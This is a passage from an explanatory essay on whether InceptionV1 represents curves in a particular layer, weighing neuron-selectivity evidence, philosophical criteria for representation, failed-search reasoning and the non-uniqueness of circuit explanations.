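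The study also does not establish that curves first appear in layer 2. Layer 3 alone has more than 1,400 features, so a sample of 200 could easily miss a few curve detectors in any layer, and the researchers' "line" category includes curved lines. When the researchers traced how the network recognises a Granny Smith apple, the most similar feature in the next layer was always part of the circuit, which suggests that the running total carries many features forward. A fairer comparison with mixed3b would use large curves that cross several patches and look for the first layer where a feature responds to their orientation.

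## From a feature's layer to a claim about representation

Once researchers have found curve detectors in a layer, it is tempting to say that the network represents curves there. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on AI interpretability and the philosophy of cognitive science, gives a typical question of this kind: does an image classifier detect fur at earlier layers than limbs? For curves, the reasoning goes like this:

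1. Some units in layer L respond selectively to curves.
2. A selective response to something is a representation of it.
3. The other layers have no such units.
4. Therefore the network represents curves in layer L and nowhere else.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, even if all three premises are true. Under these premises, a selective response is sufficient for representation, but "nowhere else" requires it to be necessary too. In InceptionV1, for example, the layer after mixed4c still carries the car feature without having a pure car detector. A defender of the argument therefore has to add a premise or weaken the conclusion to "the network represents curves at least in layer L".

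### How selective is selective enough?

The ten curve neurons in mixed3b satisfy the premise about selectivity quite well, but a sceptic can set a stricter standard. Gale and colleagues describe units in small recurrent networks that separate one letter perfectly, such as a unit that responds more strongly to every word with a "j" than to any word without one. The best unit they found in AlexNet responded to only 8% of monarch butterflies more strongly than to every other image. Neuron 3b:379 would surely fail this test on photographs too.

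That standard is unreasonable for curves, because a curve flattens gradually into a line, with no point where the response should jump. A better premise is that the neuron's activation rises as the image gets closer to a curve of the preferred orientation. The tests with photographs and drawings support this.

Another worry is that a neuron might respond to something that merely accompanies curves. Olah and colleagues remark that people lack clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that is highly correlated with the object. For curves, the drawings largely rule out a texture detector, since a plain arc on a plain background has almost no texture to detect.

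### Carrying information, being used and being wrong

Whether a selective response is a representation depends on what "representation" means. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that machine learning researchers often call any internal activation a representation. In that sense a selective response is a representation by definition, and concluding that the network represents curves adds nothing to the observation that some units respond to them. Philosophers of cognitive science usually want a representation to explain something the network does. For example, they might claim that the network would have failed to recognise a clock if it hadn't represented the curve of the rim.

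Carrying information is not enough to make something a representation. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes, but no cognitive system has to be involved. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a rock. Both convey information, but the thermometer also has the function of representing temperature. On this view, a representation, unlike information, can be false.

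Harding proposes three criteria:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Harding treats these as building blocks for a theory of representation and turns each into an experiment. For information, the experiment is a probe, whose errors set a minimum on what the activations contain:

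information ≥ entropy of the property − average loss of the probe

If 36 curve orientations are equally common, the entropy of orientation is log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits. A probe with an average loss of 2 bits on new images would show that the layer carries at least 3.2 bits of information about orientation. Mixed3b would almost certainly pass this test, because its curve neurons are tuned to orientation.

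The test for use is harder. The researcher alters the activations so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about curves, while probes for other properties give nearly the same results. If the output then gets worse in the way expected from losing information about curves, the system was using that information. Harding gives the example of a language model continuing "the man with the children", which assigns 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". A shift to 50% each suggests that the model has lost information about whether the subject is singular or plural. A shift to 99% on "was" may also lower its score, but for some other reason. Setting the ten curve neurons to zero would not pass this test by itself, because it might also remove information about lines or contrast.

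Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) apply a similar condition to brains: a pattern of activity represents something if its function is to convey information about that thing to downstream regions, which use the information to produce successful behaviour. The curve neurons meet part of this condition, because neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from them in the way one would expect. These connections don't establish whether the input helps the network to name objects.

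Neuroscientists often don't ask whether the brain uses the information they decode. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They consider the dictum false because researchers rarely know which information their classifier has picked up. For example, classifiers decode motion more reliably from V1, an early visual area, than from MT+, a later one. Yet most cells in MT+ encode the direction of motion, and fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, De Brigard and colleagues also reject claims about representation based on decoding.

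This criticism weakens the evidence from probes more than the case for curve neurons. Ranking layers by probe accuracy could repeat the mistake about motion, whereas the curve neurons resemble the direction-selective cells in MT+. Part of the problem also comes from brain scanners, which combine the activity of many cells, while every activation in InceptionV1 can be read exactly. Still, a selective response is only a correlation between a neuron's activity and an image, so evidence that the network uses the response has to come from the weights and from interventions.

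Not everyone accepts all three criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has conditions close to Harding's for information and use, but drops misrepresentation because it holds that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. Neuroscience has no agreed definition either. In *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, researchers generally agreed that the field has no general theory of neural representation, and one answered, "We don't know how the brain represents." So anyone who says that mixed3b represents curves should say which criteria they mean. The evidence is good for information and for use by the next layer, but much less complete for use in the final answer.

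### A curve neuron that fires without a curve

The OpenAI group thought that some of 3b:379's output came from noisy images that made it misfire. Calling these responses misfires assumes that the neuron's function is to detect curves. Suppose it fires at curves and occasionally at the frayed edge of a doormat. It might represent curves and misrepresent the doormat, or it might represent "curve or frayed edge" and be accurate in both cases. Its responses are the same under both interpretations, so testing it on more images can't determine which is correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

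Harding looks at how later layers use the activations. Activations that carry no information about curves can't misrepresent them. If the activations generally do carry this information, a particular activation misrepresents when it leads later layers to process the image as if it had a curve that isn't there. The test is to correct that activation, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the output improves.

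Suppose the network classifies the doormat as a car wheel. A researcher could lower 3b:379's activation at the frayed edge to the level that a straight edge usually causes. If "doormat" then becomes more likely, the original activation was an error. If it becomes less likely, later layers may have been using the activation as a sign of fraying, which favours the other reading.

One activation will rarely change the network's final answer, so it would be easier to measure the effect on the circle detector in mixed4a. But the researcher would then need to know what the circle detector should do, which is the same problem one layer later. The training labels specify only the correct names of objects. A claim that a neuron in mixed3b has made an error therefore depends on some account of how curves help the network name objects.

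Without such a test, the pattern of odd responses is a rough guide to which ones are errors. Neuron 4e:55 responds to the fronts of cars as well as to cat faces, and it would be strange to call its response to every car an error. A weak response to a straight line isn't clearly an error either, because later neurons receive only a small number, which is appropriate for a poor match. Rare, strong responses that affect later neurons as a curve would are better candidates for errors. For 3b:379, error seems more likely than a second meaning, because neither the optimised images nor the weights show a second kind of pattern.

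The answer also depends on what does the representing, which philosophers call the vehicle. Harding argues that a single activation carries information only relative to a way of decoding the whole pattern of activations. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, suggests that one network can have several vehicles in several formats. The vehicle here could be 3b:379 alone or the whole curve family, and the layer is mixed3b in either case. If it is the family, some apparent errors may disappear. A real curve that excites 3b:379 often excites its neighbours too. If the doormat excites 3b:379 alone, the family's combined response may not match its response to any curve, and a later neuron that takes input from all ten needn't respond as it would to a curve.

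### What a failed search can show

InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four consecutive layers, so the premise that other layers lack them is false for that network. The same inference could be wrong for other features and networks. It would have been wrong within mixed3b, where a search of single neurons could not have found the curve directions that Gorton later identified.

How much a failed search should count depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a layer contains curve detectors, and that the search would find them 60% of the time if they were there. After the search fails, the chance that the layer contains them is still

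(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

With a search that succeeds 95% of the time, it would be about 5%.

Sparse autoencoders make finding a feature more likely, but a large number of features doesn't guarantee a thorough search. Bozoukov cites an autoencoder with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were alive, and notes that up to 90% can end up never activating. An autoencoder can also waste live features on ever finer divisions of something common.

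A search that could support a claim of absence would need to cover:

- every branch of the layer, and directions as well as neurons;
- curves of all sizes that fit the receptive field, at closely spaced orientations and with either side dark;
- the full range of activations, since the strongest responses may be to something else;
- several autoencoders of different sizes, each trained more than once;
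- a positive control, which means running the same search where curve detectors are known to exist.

A researcher can use the positive control to measure whether the search's success rate is nearer 60% or 95%. Mixed3b is the obvious layer to try it on. A harder control would be to spread each of a set of hand-written curve detectors over many neurons and check whether the search recovers them.

Even a thorough search can rule out only the forms of feature it looked for. Every earlier layer contains information about curves, so "there are no curves in conv2d1" has to mean that no neuron or direction there responds to them selectively. Sometimes the architecture is better evidence than any search. For example, conv2d0's receptive field is too narrow to tell a large curve from a line.

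### Is there a single place for curve detection?

A case from neuroscience shows that finding a region highly selective for a feature is no reason to think information about that feature is missing elsewhere. Early brain-imaging studies isolated the fusiform face area, which researchers interpreted as a highly specialised module for faces. Ritchie and colleagues recount that Haxby and colleagues then left that area out of their data and could still distinguish faces using the rest of the visual pathway. By Ritchie and colleagues' own argument, this doesn't prove that the rest of the pathway represents faces.

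In InceptionV1, the weights are already evidence against the claim that curves are represented in a single layer, because mixed3b builds its curve detectors partly from those in mixed3a. Later neurons might still depend on mixed3b for clean information about curves. Removing both the curve neurons and the curve directions from mixed3b would test this. If the large circle detector in mixed4a still responded to drawn circles, it could detect them from lines or other shapes. Removing the early curve detectors from mixed3a instead would show how well mixed3b can detect curves without them. The single-layer claim would require the removal in mixed3b to severely disrupt later responses to curves, and it would also require a convincing search of the other layers.

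### Does the order of the layers show what builds what?

Edges appear before curves in InceptionV1, and curves before most objects, but this order doesn't show that the network builds each from the last. A neuron can take input only from earlier layers, so the order limits which features it could use without identifying those it does use. Mixed3a, for example, contains early curve detectors and nine detectors for black and white versus colour. Going by order alone, either group could be an input to the full curve detectors. Determining how much each contributes requires examining the weights.

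The weights support the sequence from lines to curves to circles, but the sequence is more complicated for features closer to whole objects. Olah and colleagues describe a dog-head circuit that spans four layers. Separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to both. The components include eyes, snouts and fur, and some of them also affect the later neurons more directly. Curves may well help to detect an eye, but fur is a texture, so the circuit doesn't build a dog head from curves alone.

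To show that the network builds an object detector from curves, a researcher would have to trace the weights from the curve family through every layer up to that detector, and then change them. Olah and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. One such prediction is that weakening the connections from curve detectors to circle detectors will reduce the response to wheels but not to car windows. This prediction could easily be wrong, so it is a much better test than the order of the layers.

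### Does the network need curves to name objects?

The network could detect curves, use them to detect circles, and still hardly use them in its final classification. Olah and colleagues acknowledge sceptical research suggesting that image networks rely mainly or only on texture, local structure or patterns people can't perceive. Curve detectors are compatible with the milder versions of this view. A network might detect a dog's outline well but still classify the dog as a Siberian husky because of its fur.

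The dog-head circuit is evidence against the extreme version, that the network uses only texture. Some of the circuit's neurons respond to a head joined to a neck, but only if the head is on the correct side. Classifying by texture alone would not require neurons that detect this arrangement. The circuit is therefore evidence that the network uses the arrangement of parts, but not that it uses curves.

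The direct test applies Harding's criterion of use to the network's final classification. If the network uses curves, removing information about them from the whole layer should reduce accuracy more than removing the same number of random directions, especially for clocks and wheels. Pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a clock filled with fur, would also help. If the network classifies the picture as a clock before the removal and as an animal afterwards, that is good evidence that it relied on curves. A small loss of accuracy spread over all 1,000 classes would be harder to interpret, since any large disturbance in mixed3b might cause one.

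### Many explanations for one network

All these tests assume that there is one right explanation to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined that assumption by training networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The toy bend detector, which finds a bend when one segment tilts up and the other tilts down, performs the same calculation. There are at least two ways to do it:

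- at least one segment tilts up, but not both;
- the shape is an arch, or it is a valley.

The method that checks for arches and valleys uses an arch detector as an intermediate step, but the other method does not. So whether such a network "detects arches" can depend on which explanation one accepts.

The example network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit within it and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also started with two candidate algorithms and changed neurons' values to find ones that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The tests therefore could not determine what the network was computing or where.

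The problem got worse in larger networks, where the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, which is mildly encouraging for anyone studying a network that has to distinguish 1,000 classes. But a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

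Méloux and colleagues admit that their networks differ drastically from large models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. That's fair, though XOR has only four input combinations, apart from the noise they added, so many explanations can fit all the data. A proposed curve detector has to respond correctly to thousands of different drawings, which should rule out far more competing explanations.

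In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more general problem for causal abstraction, a method in which a researcher proposes an algorithm and looks for a map between its variables and the network's activations. The researcher then swaps values between two inputs, in both the algorithm and the network. If the outputs change in the same way, the algorithm counts as a description of the network. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm fits any network that solves the task, under some further assumptions, including that no layer loses information about the input.

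In one experiment, they trained a three-layer network to decide whether the items in two pairs were either equal in both pairs or unequal in both. How well each layer matched two proposed algorithms depended on the maps used. With linear maps, the match became much worse in the third layer, which could suggest where the network does the comparison, whereas more complicated maps gave a nearly perfect match in every layer. Such maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. In another experiment, complicated maps perfectly matched untrained language models to an algorithm for working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

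The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In these experiments, however, the learned maps did work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks encode information.

Research on curve detectors makes a strong assumption of this kind, that features are single neurons or directions. The assumption helps here because a good match with a single neuron is much less likely to be an accident than a good match found with a complicated map. In the experiments, maps restricted to individual neurons generally fitted worst, and simple maps improved during training, while the most complicated maps fitted well from the start.

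Progress may also be possible without a unique explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation without identifying it. So far it has been demonstrated on toy models and language models. A version for image classifiers might help compare curve detectors between networks.

### The argument from converging evidence

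The best defence of the curve detectors is that quite different kinds of evidence agree. Méloux and colleagues recommend something similar, suggesting that an explanation becomes more trustworthy when it passes many criteria. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe recent calls for interpretability research to make claims that are falsifiable and reproducible. Several rival accounts of 3b:379 were open to refutation, and the results went against them:

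| Rival account | Evidence that seems to fit | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| It detects clocks | Many of the top photographs show clocks | Plain drawn arcs excite it strongly |
| It detects any edge at a suitable angle | It responds weakly to lines and corners | Its response grows as a corner becomes rounder |
| It detects a texture that accompanies curves | Photographs contain both | It responds to curves without the texture |
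| It detects curves and something unrelated | Some images without a labelled curve make it fire | Optimised images and weights show no second pattern |

The last rival explanation is the hardest to rule out. Even so, Olah and colleagues say their seven arguments seem to meet the standards of evidence used in neuroscience.

Counting the seven tests can exaggerate how strong the case is, because they overlap. Four of them measure how the neurons respond to images, and the hand-written circuit relies on the group's reading of the incoming weights. If a false account had an even chance of passing each test, it would pass seven unrelated tests 1 time in 128, but the figure is 1 in 8 if we count only responses, incoming weights and outgoing weights as separate. The same group also did nearly all the original work, much of it on one neuron. Gorton's later results, from drawn curves and sparse autoencoders,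 are valuable partly because they came from someone else.

The most persuasive evidence is the agreement between responses and weights, because another account would have to explain both. A neuron that recognised clocks by their hands and numerals might respond to many of the same photographs as 3b:379, but there would be no reason for its weights to form an arc of smaller curve detectors.

However, all seven arguments are about the curve neurons in mixed3b, so their agreement can't show that other layers lack curve detectors. It is also compatible with different descriptions of mixed3b itself. In the older account, ten directions are special because they are neurons, but in the block model of Fel and colleagues, no individual direction is special because rotating the axes within a block makes no difference. Fel and colleagues found that blocks describe activations more compactly than single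 directions do, but they made that comparison in DINOv3, a newer vision model. Repeating it on mixed3b would test more directly which description suits the curve detectors.
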